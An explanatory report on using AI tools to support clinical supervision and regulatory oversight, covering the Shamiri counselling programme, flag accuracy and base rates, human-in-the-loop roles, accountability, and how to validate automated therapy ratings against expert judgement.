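# AI-supported feedback and monitoring in clinical and regulatory oversight

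## What AI-supported oversight is and what accountability requires

AI-supported oversight is the use of software to help supervisors, inspectors and regulators check work that they answer for but cannot examine in full. In health care, this work is mostly consultations, therapy sessions, scans and notes. In regulation, it is licence applications, inspection records and incident reports. Software can process all of it. Most disagreement in the field is about how much the software should decide on its own and who explains the outcome when it is wrong.

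Shamiri, a school counselling programme in Kenya, trains young adults without clinical qualifications to lead four weeks of group sessions aimed at reducing depression and anxiety among secondary school students. Each clinical supervisor looks after about ten of these lay providers and meets them for an hour a week. If each provider leads one group a week, a supervisor's providers hold about forty sessions a month, and a programme with hundreds of providers holds hundreds every week. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervisors relied on the providers' own accounts and whatever notes existed. Supervisors occasionally asked for a recording, but had no time to listen to whole sessions systematically.

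The programme's tool, shamiriAI, can process every uploaded recording. It transcribes the mixture of English, Kiswahili and Sheng that the groups speak and masks the names of people, schools and places. It then passes the transcript, together with measurements of pitch, pauses and turn-taking, to a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read records and write comments on them. The LLM rates the session from 1 to 7 on six aspects, including whether the provider covered the required content and kept to the protocol. It also lists strengths, points to improve and topics for the next supervision meeting. The report goes only to the supervisor, who decides what to pass on to the provider.

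She can probably read all the reports at forty a month, but at four hundred she would have to choose among them, as she once chose among recordings.

### Oversight in clinics and in regulation

Oversight here means checking the work of a person, organisation or system and having the authority to correct it. A researcher who codes therapy recordings for a journal article checks the work but has no authority over the therapist, so the coding is not oversight. The practitioner is the person whose work someone oversees, such as a clinician or an employee of a regulated firm. The reviewer is the supervisor or inspector who examines cases and can act on them.

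Clinical oversight includes supervision, in which a senior clinician reviews a junior's cases, both to protect patients and to teach. In peer review, colleagues of similar standing examine one another's work. In quality assurance, an organisation samples work and compares it with a standard. In second reading, common in radiology, another clinician interprets the same image. These forms of oversight involve less direct observation than their names suggest. da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* that a supervisor who relies on a trainee's account never sees some of the practice, and that trainees may withhold things that matter. The same gap exists in general practice. Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues (2026) report in *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*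 that trainee doctors in the Italian province of South Tyrol may manage their own patient lists while their tutors supervise mostly afterwards or from a distance.

Even when services record everything, people review only a small share of it. In a trial of remote treatment for chronic pain, *Comparing the clinical and cost-effectiveness of remote (telehealth and online) cognitive behavioral therapy-based treatments*, the team recorded all sessions unless a participant declined or the equipment failed. Reviewers checked a random 5% of each health coach's sessions for six months after the coach reached proficiency, then one session every six months. The quality assurance manager in *An Adaptive Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Intervention for Youth with HIV* reviewed at least 20% of each worker's recorded calls for three months. The requirement then fell to 10% if 90% of the reviewed calls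 had followed the checklist. Both were research trials, which probably have more money for reviewing recordings than ordinary clinics.

Regulatory oversight covers inspecting sites, reviewing what firms submit (such as a licence application or safety file) and monitoring incoming reports such as complaints. A regulator knows most firms only through their paperwork, unlike a supervisor who knows her ten providers by name. It also has powers of compulsion that no supervisor has. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), expects AI to help regulators detect non-compliance earlier, find anomalies in large datasets and decide where to send inspectors first.

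### Flag, score, comment, decide

A feedback tool is software that analyses records of work and returns a flag, a score or a comment to the practitioner or the reviewer. A flag signals that a case may need attention; people usually call it an alert when it interrupts someone's work. A score places the case on a scale. A comment describes the work in words and may suggest what to do differently. The Ministry for Regulation distinguishes predictive AI, which classifies or scores using past data, from generative AI, which writes text. A predictive system trained on inconsistent or unfair past decisions tends to repeat them, while a generative one can produce fluent statements with no basis in fact.

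Software can also make decisions itself, rejecting an application or dropping a site from the inspection list without any person having acted. A tool that does this has gone beyond feedback. This can happen unintentionally because the functions overlap. A score with a cut-off is a flag, and if inspectors visit only flagged sites, the flag in practice determines that the remaining sites get no visit. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for a related problem with recommendations, where a person accepts a system's output mainly because a system produced it and so adds nothing to the decision. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were already deciding alone.

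### How often a flag is right

To tell whether a flag is right, an evaluator needs a judgement or outcome to compare it with, called a reference standard. For shamiriAI, Lilan and colleagues used the average of ratings by two human supervisors from other sites, neither of whom had seen the tool's scores.

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem. Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the problem. It affects reviewers most directly, because they spend their day on flagged cases.

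Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 sessions, of which 20 contain a serious lapse, a base rate of 2%. It flags 18 of the 20 lapses and 98 of the 980 sound sessions. The supervisor receives 116 flags, of which 18 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 16%. The other two lapses are among the 884 unflagged sessions, which nobody opens. If 200 of the sessions had contained a lapse, the same tool would have had a positive predictive value of 69%. A buyer who is told only the sensitivity and specificity therefore can't estimate how many flags reviewers will receive or what share of them will be correct.

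These figures do not measure the reviewer's own behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. The EDPS cites experimental evidence of this bias even among experienced radiologists.

### In, on and over the loop

Guidance documents usually describe the reviewer's role by its position relative to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and people who look only at aggregates learn late about harm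 to individuals. The book recommends layering the three roles according to what is at stake.

Other authorities use the words differently. In its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), the PDPC, Singapore's data protection commission, uses both "over the loop" and "on the loop" for a supervisor who can take control when the system encounters something unexpected. So a contract that promises a human over the loop might mean a person watching live or a committee that reads quarterly totals. *Humanwashing* (2026) questions whether the metaphor conveys anything about control. Engineers meant a control loop, a path from sensor to controller to actuator and back, but in everyday speech being in the loop means being kept informed. A manager who receives a weekly email of scores is in the loop in the everyday sense but has no control over the system.

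Lilan and colleagues use the reversed phrase "AI in the loop" for shamiriAI. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it only for arrangements in which people run the process and the AI informs them. The main danger in these arrangements is that a person misreads the output or relies on it too much. When the AI runs the process and people intervene selectively, the main danger is that the system takes a wrong action.

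Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing "in the loop" from "on the loop" by the person's causal role rather than by the spatial metaphor. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them. In their view, these roles differ in kind, whereas older scales of automation put "the computer acts if the human approves" one step away from "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", as though the second only gave the machine a little more authority.

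Suppose software draws up an inspectorate's list of sites to visit in the coming month. If no inspector can leave until the manager signs the list, she is a gate, even if signing is routine. If the list goes out on Monday unless she strikes something off over the weekend, she is a switch. Baum and Laux would call either role synchronous, because her correction can still arrive before the list takes effect. If she instead reviews last quarter's lists and has the scoring adjusted, her role is asynchronous. This changes future lists but doesn't restore sites the software wrongly left off earlier ones. She might also rule in advance that every care home gets a visit within three years whatever its score, and revise that rule as results come in. This anticipatory mode doesn't correct individual cases either, but it limits how badly any list can go wrong.

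The classification depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. Shamiri's supervisor is a gate for feedback, since all of it passes through her before reaching the provider. But she has no part in producing the score and reads it only after the session, so her influence on the students begins the following week. Courts face the same difficulty. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision, even though a score looks like an input to someone else's decision.

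Their most contestable claim is that oversight always belongs to the switch role. They write that an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially; a clerk who has to click "approve" on every case is a gate and may be overseeing nothing. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in action Summary* asks for much the same competence, which it calls "human in the loop". It wants people who can challenge an output and defend a decision independently of it. The vocabulary is unlikely to settle soon, but the taxonomy is still useful because it prompts anyone assessing a scheme to ask what happens to a case if the reviewer does nothing.

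One person often holds both roles. Shamiri's supervisor relays the tool's feedback and is also the person best placed to notice when the tool is wrong. Baum and Laux worry about how prolonged use affects such a person. Their example is an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system until her own sense of which patients are in danger follows the system's model. She can still overrule the system, but she does so using judgement it helped to form. They suggest adding a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or a design that shows reviewers where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark, though they concede that neither removes the tension.

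### Actor, forum, consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens argues for defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything good in an organisation, from openness to courtesy, and an observer can check whether it is met. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional association. Most reviewers are both actor and forum. A Shamiri provider, for example, answers to a supervisor, who answers to the programme's managers and, as a registered psychologist or counsellor, to a national board.

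Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens includes consequences because their possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. They can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone, for example, may still secure redress. On this view, transparency alone is not accountability. A regulator that publishes its risk scores online has informed the public, but no particular body has to examine the scores and nobody has to reply.

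Accountability differs from both causal responsibility and legal liability. Suppose a student hints at self-harm in a group session, the provider moves on, and no one follows up. The causes might include the provider's inexperience, a garbled line of transcript and a recorder with a flat battery, so causes can be things as well as people. Liability concerns whether the law makes someone pay or punishes them. In many legal systems, an employer can owe compensation for an employee's mistake without being at fault. A supervisor may also have to explain to her professional board a lapse that no court would take up. Accountability determines who must give an account, and to which forum. The forum then works out the causes as part of its job. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who writes that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning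 causality and responsibility".

A feedback tool can give a forum much of the information it needs, such as the transcript, the score and the passage that lowered the score, but it cannot be the actor. Nobody can place a duty on software, and software has no licence, income or reputation to lose. An organisation can retrain the tool or switch it off, which resembles a sanction, but the consequences fall on the organisation and perhaps the vendor. Asking an LLM why it gave a session a score of 3 is also different from questioning an actor, because the LLM generates new text that may not match what produced the score.

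Bovens counts organisations as actors, even though a company is not a person. A tool differs from a company because it has no officers who must speak for it and no assets that a forum can reach, though legislators might one day give it some equivalent.

The Ministry for Regulation concludes that accountability stays with the legally authorised decision-makers, "not with the tool and not with the vendor". A vendor can be accountable to its customer, and the ministry advises regulators to write performance measures and audit rights into the contract. The regulator still has a duty to explain a refused licence to the applicant.

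The shamiriAI tool changes what a forum, such as a supervisor's board, can ask. Before the tool, a supervisor could truthfully tell her board that she had no way of hearing a particular session. Once a report on that session exists, the board can ask whether she opened it and, if she did, why she agreed with it. An organisation that generates many more reports than its reviewers can read makes them answerable for more than they can check. It risks nominal review, which is human review that exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the result.

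## Deciding what the tool may do and what stays with a person

Supervising a therapist involves several jobs, and an error does more damage in some than in others. Someone has to find out what happened in the session, compare it with a standard, notice danger, help the therapist improve and occasionally take a problem to an outside body. A service that makes a single decision about AI for supervision will probably give the tool too much authority in one of these jobs and too little in another. Listing the jobs and deciding separately what the tool may do in each is safer.

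### Four questions for each step

The service should first consider how much harm an error would do and, separately, whether anyone could undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists both in its framework for delegating tasks to AI agents, and treats drafting an email as reversible but sending it as irreversible. A supervisor can easily withdraw a harsh comment on a session, but a suspended therapist may already have lost her patients and income by the time a board lifts the suspension.

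It also matters whether anyone will find out if the tool was right. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks whose results are hard to verify need either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Regulators often learn the truth only about the sites a tool flags. An inspector who visits a flagged site learns whether the flag was right, but if nobody visits the unflagged sites, the tool's misses stay hidden and it seems more accurate than it is.

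Some steps apply a rule, such as checking that an application includes a signature, while others call for discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) is written for Australian agencies that want legislation to authorise automated decisions. Its examples of judgement include whether to begin an investigation and whether someone is a "fit and proper person". It warns that Senate committees will look for systems that fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly where each case deserves a decision on its merits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 checklist, which Government News reproduces in *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, tells agencies to map where a decision path involves judgement and to take legal advice before automating it.

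The remaining question is whether the affected person can contest the result. To do so, she must know that the step took place, see the material behind it and reach someone with the power to change the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues don't include this among their eleven task characteristics, perhaps because in ordinary delegation the person who hands over the task also suffers from a bad result and can complain. In oversight, a bad result harms the practitioner or a patient.

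*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, shows one way to combine such answers. It rates how well structured a task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has performed on that type of task, then uses a matrix to set a default level of autonomy. A well-structured, easily verified task on which the AI has a mature record gets the highest tier, 4, if errors would be minor, but only tier 2 if they would be serious. The matrix restricts AI where output is hard to verify and errors would be serious. The AI's performance rating can rise only through evidence gathered at lower tiers, so a vendor can't obtain more autonomy for its tool by pointing to its general abilities.

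Canadian federal departments have to score their projects with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of design and again before launch. The tool has 65 questions on risk, including some about reversibility and duration, and 41 on mitigation, including some about recourse. Under its instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so an unknown risk is scored as a low one. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points reduces its risk score by 15%. A project with 90 of the 169 risk points would then drop from 53% (Level III) to 45% (Level II).

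The difference can determine whether a person has to make the final decision. Before amendments that the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates to June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV but not at the two lower levels. A department could therefore remove that requirement by using good mitigation to lower the level, even though the decision was no easier to reverse.

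### A psychotherapy service, step by step

A psychotherapy service that records sessions with its patients' consent might want a tool to transcribe them, rate the therapists' skills, spot sessions in which a therapist should have assessed suicide risk but didn't, coach the therapists, and help decide when to refer a therapist to a professional regulator. The last column of the table gives the most that the tool should do at each step.

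| Step | Harm from an error | Does the truth emerge? | Rule or discretion | Can the affected person contest it? | Tool's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | Small alone, larger when later steps use the text | Yes, on replay | Rule | Yes, while the recording exists | Decide |
| Rate skills | Moderate; a low score can follow a therapist | Partly, since expert raters differ | Discretion within a rubric | Yes, with the supervisor | Score |
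| Spot missed risk assessments | Possibly fatal if missed; minutes lost if false | On replay, for whether the therapist asked | Mostly rule | The therapist can dispute a flag; the patient never learns of a missed one | Flag |
| Coach | Small and reversible | Slowly | Discretion | Yes, and the therapist can ignore it | Comment |
| Refer | Severe for the therapist, or for patients if the service fails to refer | Late, if ever | Discretion | Only after the damage has begun | Comment on the evidence only |

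The tool in effect determines what the transcript says, because later steps use the text before anyone approves it. Checking every line would take at least as long as listening to the session, which the service doesn't have time to do. Staff can use the recording to correct errors afterwards, but the errors tend to affect important passages. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition for Clinical Documentation* (2026), a review, reports that speech recognition in psychiatric settings missed about one in five depression-related terms and did even worse on utterances about self-harm. It also found that software often drops short replies such as "don't know". *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) describes how a mistake about who is speaking can turn a clinician's question into the patient's statement.

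Sessions with an interpreter need more caution. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two commercial products that turn consultations into notes, using simulated encounters that contained 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other 12. Of the ten errors that affected the patient's words, the products carried over eight and ten respectively. The numbers are small, but it would be sensible for someone who speaks the patient's language to hear the original before the service relies on such a transcript.

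A score is a suitable way to rate skills because a supervisor can compare it with the passages it is based on and with other sessions. The service should first test how closely the tool agrees with expert raters. It should also not let a score trigger consequences automatically, such as taking a therapist off the rota for scoring below 3.

For suicide risk, the service should use the tool only to check whether the therapist asked about it. Predicting whether the patient is in danger is much harder. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026) concludes that existing work does not prove such models ready for real-time decisions in adolescent services. Many of the studies rely on old records, and they often merge suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour under one label. A supervisor can confirm whether the therapist asked by replaying a few minutes of audio, so a flag should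 link to the recording as well as the text. A missing flag is more dangerous than a mistaken one. If a patient says that her sister asked whether she was suicidal and the software attributes the words to the therapist, the session passes the check even if the therapist never asked. The tool therefore must not be allowed to certify that a session was safe.

Coaching tolerates more error, since a therapist can ignore poor advice. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors, found that AI feedback during practice with simulated clients improved their use of reflections and questions, while practice alone was not enough. But simulated clients can't be harmed, and Wiedermann and colleagues find that the evidence in general practice training supports such tools only as an adjunct to human supervision. The tool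 can give feedback directly to the therapist, provided she knows she can discuss any disagreement with a supervisor.

The decision to refer a therapist stays with a named senior clinician. The tool may assemble the relevant passages, with times and links to the audio, but it should not score how far a therapist deserves referral, because the score would probably influence how the clinician read everything afterwards. The Australian note covers government decisions, not a private clinic's referrals, but its concern about fixed criteria still applies. A rule that three missed assessments lead to referral would refer a therapist who missed three while covering the crisis rota for a month, but not one who missed a single assessment and falsified the notes. Where a regulator requires a service to report certain conduct, the clinician has less discretion, but someone still has to judge whether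 the conduct took place. The clinician should also hear the therapist's account before deciding.

### Points of consequence and the choices before them

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation divides the work in a similar way. In its guidance, the ministry says human involvement matters most at "points of consequence", meaning licensing decisions, enforcement action, compliance assessments and any decision that someone may review, appeal or challenge. It considers AI best suited to lower-risk functions that need neither a statutory decision nor a judgement about anyone's suitability. Examples are triaging applications by risk, checking them for missing information, validating data against known rules and flagging inconsistencies for a person.

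One case is an assistant at the Department of Conservation, which licenses activities on public land. Advisers ask it questions in plain language, and it answers from long statutory and policy documents, with citations. Advisers can check an answer by opening the cited document, and authorised staff still decide each application. About 30 of the 80 to 100 potential users use it repeatedly.

Triage is less clearly a lower-risk task. It is one if a low risk score only moves an application down the queue, but not if the regulator never examines low-scoring applications, like an inspectorate that visits only flagged sites.

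The guidance also notes that people influence a system before it produces anything, when they choose the tool, define the problem, select the data and design the governance. The Ministry for Regulation's short companion, *Organisational integration is key*, advises that human judgement should influence AI "at every stage, not just at the point of review".

The psychotherapy service makes such a choice when it defines a suicide-risk assessment, and the definition affects more cases than the person who writes it will review in a year. If the definition requires a spoken question, the tool will flag a therapist who used a written questionnaire before the session. If any conversation about mood counts, the tool will pass sessions in which nobody asked about suicide. A supervisor who sees only the flags will quickly notice the first problem but may never notice the second.

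### Does adding a person improve the decision?

The ministry holds that authorised people, not automated systems, must make decisions that affect rights, obligations or public trust. Canada's directive took the same position for its higher levels. The main empirical challenge to this position is that involving a person can make the result worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = -0.23). The combination beat both when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = -0.54).

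Two tasks from one of those experiments show the pattern. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. Putting a person in charge therefore meant about 40 fewer correct answers per thousand than using the AI alone. When the task was to classify images of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

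Those experiments mostly predate current language models. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. It similarly found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = -0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check.

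*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that where answers are checkable and AI is already stronger, the human contribution has repeatedly been negative "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed". The paper relies on the 2024 meta-analysis for much of this argument, so it adds little independent evidence, but its qualification matters when deciding whether to remove the person. In over 95% of the systems in that meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked through the whole problem. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the analysis was exploratory and can't establish a cause. This gives modest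 support to allocating work step by step, and counts against asking a supervisor to redo what the tool has already done better.

### Measuring people as strictly as machines

Hardoon (2026) argues in *The 'human exception' in AI governance* that people and AI are fallible controllers in the same loop and should be subject to the same measurements. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, notes that call centres require full transcripts and continuous monitoring for an AI voice agent but judge the human operators on the same calls by occasional sampling. He would add fatigue monitoring, bias audits and limits on authority for people, and he accepts that some will find this dehumanising.

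His column offers no data, but the basic complaint is fair. A service that knows its tool's error rate but not its supervisors' can't tell whether their review improves anything. It could start by recording how often supervisors overrule a flag and having a second clinician, who hasn't seen the flag, judge a sample of those sessions. Measuring supervisors by how often they agree with the tool would be a mistake, because it would teach them to agree with it.

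It is hard to measure a person and a tool by the same standard when the work is rare or has no agreed answer. A service that refers two therapists a year will never have a meaningful accuracy figure for referrals by either. Even if their scores were equal, the two would not be interchangeable, because only the clinician can answer to a professional board for a referral.

### Who answers for the earlier choices

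Suppose a manager, worried about workload, sets the cut-off for flags too high, and the tool misses a lapse as a result. The supervisor never saw the session, so she can't explain why nobody reviewed it, and disciplining her wouldn't change the cut-off. The argument that a reviewer at the end of the chain cannot be accountable for earlier choices seems correct here, however conscientious she is.

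Governments have begun to write rules that reflect this. Canada's directive makes a senior official responsible for the impact assessment, bias testing, data quality and staff training. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extends the rules to any system that supports a decision at any point, including cases where an officer makes the final decision.

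By contrast, under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's approach, legislation that authorises automated decisions must name someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of the agency. The law then treats the system's decision as that person's own. This ensures that someone is always accountable, but a minister may know nothing about a cut-off that a project team chose two years earlier. The psychotherapy service could keep a more useful record by naming who selected the tool, who defined a risk assessment and who set the cut-off. The supervisor would still be responsible for how she handled the flags she received.

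### What accuracy leaves open

Better accuracy is a strong reason to let a tool decide when someone can check the answers and errors are easy to correct, as with transcription. The argument is weaker for tasks further down the table, partly because an accuracy figure counts all errors equally. Two tools could each be right about 95% of therapists, but one might wrongly flag sound therapists while the other clears dangerous ones. Accuracy alone can't settle which tool is better, so someone has to decide which errors are more acceptable.

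A separate problem arises when a tool replaces an officer's discretion. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic decisions to cancel income support. These decisions took no account of the job seeker's circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* notice (2025). Even if a better system perfectly predicted what a careful officer would have decided, and so produced the right list of cancellations, an applicant with a kind of reason that no past case contained would still need someone able to consider it.

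When a person should be involved depends more on how easily the decision can be reversed than on how accurate the tool is. If a decision is easy to reverse, the tool can decide first and a person can hear appeals afterwards, provided that those affected learn of the decision and have a realistic way to object. If the harm is immediate, as when a therapist's employer learns of a referral, an appeal comes too late, so a person has to decide first.

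Keeping a person in charge still sacrifices some performance when the tool is better. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their 2024 conclusion to the aspects of performance that the experiments measured, and they accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. For a step that a service is free to automate, it should compare the clinician and tool together with the tool alone. For referral, which the service has reserved for a clinician for reasons other than performance, it should compare the clinician's performance with and without the tool.

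## Testing the tool against expert judgement

A score of 3 out of 7 for empathy is useful to a supervisor only if competent colleagues who heard the same session would have given a similar score. Vendors can usually offer some evidence of this from their own recordings. The psychotherapy service still needs to run its own test before any therapist receives a score, because its patients, languages and standards may differ from the vendor's.

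### Defining what the score measures

The test begins with the construct, the quality that the score is meant to measure. Two people can apply words such as "empathic" and "complete" differently to the same case. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, list several definitions of a complete answer to a patient's medical question. Some researchers compare the answer with a model answer, while others check whether it covers every part of the question. DeLucia and colleagues call an answer incomplete if it has an omission that could lead the patient to an unsafe decision or delay her care. An answer about a medicine could cover everything the patient asked but leave out a dangerous interaction, which would make it complete under the second definition but not the third.

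For suicide risk, the service has to decide whether it wants to know that an assessment took place or that it was adequate. A therapist might ask, "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" The patient says no, and they go back to discussing the patient's job. A tool that detects risk assessments might reasonably count this as one. An experienced supervisor would call it a bad one, because the wording invites a denial and the therapist asked nothing about plans, means or earlier attempts. The service can test detection once it has a rule about which statements count. Because a good result on detection is no evidence about adequacy, the service also needs a separate comparison of the tool's adequacy judgements with those of experts who can apply a quality rubric.

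### Experts who rate without seeing the score

At least two experts then rate the same sessions independently. They should not see the tool's score or each other's ratings and, where possible, should not know who the therapist is. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people rated therapy transcripts written by humans and by AI. The human transcripts scored much higher when raters knew which were which, even on factual correctness, although the text was the same. A supervisor who recognises the voice of a therapist she admires could probably be swayed in a similar way.

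The experts' level of agreement with each other limits what any comparison with the tool can show. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, their average has a reliability of about 0.67 by the standard formula. Even a tool that perfectly reproduced the long-run average of many such experts would correlate with this pair's average at only about 0.82. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one supervisor gives a session 2 and another gives it 6, the reference score is 4, which neither would defend. It is better to discuss such cases, tighten the rubric and rate a new batch. If the experts still can't agree, the service should probably not automate that score.

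If 2% of sessions contain a serious lapse, a random sample of 500 will include about ten such sessions, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. A service can add sessions that are more likely to contain lapses, but it must not select them using the tool's flags, because that would leave out the lapses the tool missed.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested how many unsafe chatbot answers an LLM could catch. To produce enough unsafe answers, the researchers chose cases with degraded clinical information and prompts that forced the chatbot to commit to an answer, and they made these choices without looking at the LLM's verdicts. The LLM caught all seven answers that the physicians considered unsafe, after the exclusion of one physician whose ratings diverged from the others'. With only seven unsafe answers,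 the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 59%. Because the sample was enriched for unsafe answers, the positive predictive value will be lower in daily use, and the service has to recalculate it with its own base rate.

The tool's developers must not have used any of the test sessions, and neither should the member of staff who adjusted the prompt. It is safest to put all of a therapist's sessions in either the development set or the test set, because a tool trained on some of her sessions may recognise her habits in the rest.

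### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest result to report is the percentage of sessions on which the tool and the experts agree. This percentage can look impressive when nearly all sessions are adequate. Suppose the experts call 90% of 1,000 sessions adequate, the tool also calls 90% adequate, and they agree on 86%.

| | Tool: adequate | Tool: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: adequate | 830 | 70 | 900 |
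| Experts: inadequate | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two raters who each said "adequate" 90% of the time without listening would both say it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sessions and both say "inadequate" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It is low because, as the table shows, the tool flagged only 30 of the 100 sessions that the experts found inadequate, and 70 of its 100 flags were wrong. A tool that called every session adequate would have agreed with the experts on 90% of sessions, more than this tool's 86%, but its kappa would have been zero.

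Similar raw agreement can give a quite different kappa when the categories are more balanced. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had several LLMs check whether retellings of clinical cases added medically relevant information. Two of them agreed on 86.8% of items, close to the 86% above, but their kappa was 0.70.

Buyers should also ask which kappa a vendor used. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long answers to clinical questions, favours Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however the raters used them. For the 1,000 sessions above, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72 instead of 0.22. Either version can be justified, since Cohen's kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. But a service looking for rare lapses should see the full table, so that it can calculate sensitivity and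 positive predictive value itself.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, which shows whether the tool and the experts put sessions in a similar order. It doesn't show whether they use the scale the same way. If a tool gave every session exactly one point more than the experts did, the correlation would be 1, yet therapists whom the experts had placed just below a cut-off of 3 would pass. *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* (Brinck, Soldner and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which AI evaluations of counselling were consistently higher than those of human raters. The service should therefore also compare average scores and check agreement at any cut-off it plans to use.

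### Studies of automated therapy ratings

Da Silva and colleagues provide the broadest review of this evidence, having screened 7,594 records and included 73 sources on AI in the supervision and training of mental health professionals. They sort the applications into simulated patients, automated assessment of performance, feedback for supervision, and analysis of training data. Most of the work was done in universities and high-income countries and concerns structured therapies. They did not formally appraise the quality of the studies, and some of the 73 sources are protocols or other reviews, so the total is a poor guide to how many times anyone has tested whether such tools improve training.

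In one rating study from the review, Hammerfald and colleagues used LLMs to identify microcounselling skills, the small techniques that make up a session, such as reflecting back what a client has said. The LLMs agreed with human coders with a kappa of 0.69. In another, Lubbe and colleagues had AI rate empathy, which is harder to locate in any one sentence. When the AI scored the conversation in segments, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.60, so the two sets shared about 36% of their variation.

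Lubbe and colleagues also had the model give each whole session a single rating, and found a different level of agreement. A service therefore has to validate the scoring procedure as well as the model. Scoring by segment makes it easier to trace a score to a passage, but someone has to decide how to combine the segment scores. If 49 segments score 6 and the one in which the therapist ignored a disclosure of abuse scores 1, the average is still 5.9. A service that wants to catch such moments should report the lowest segment score as well as the average.

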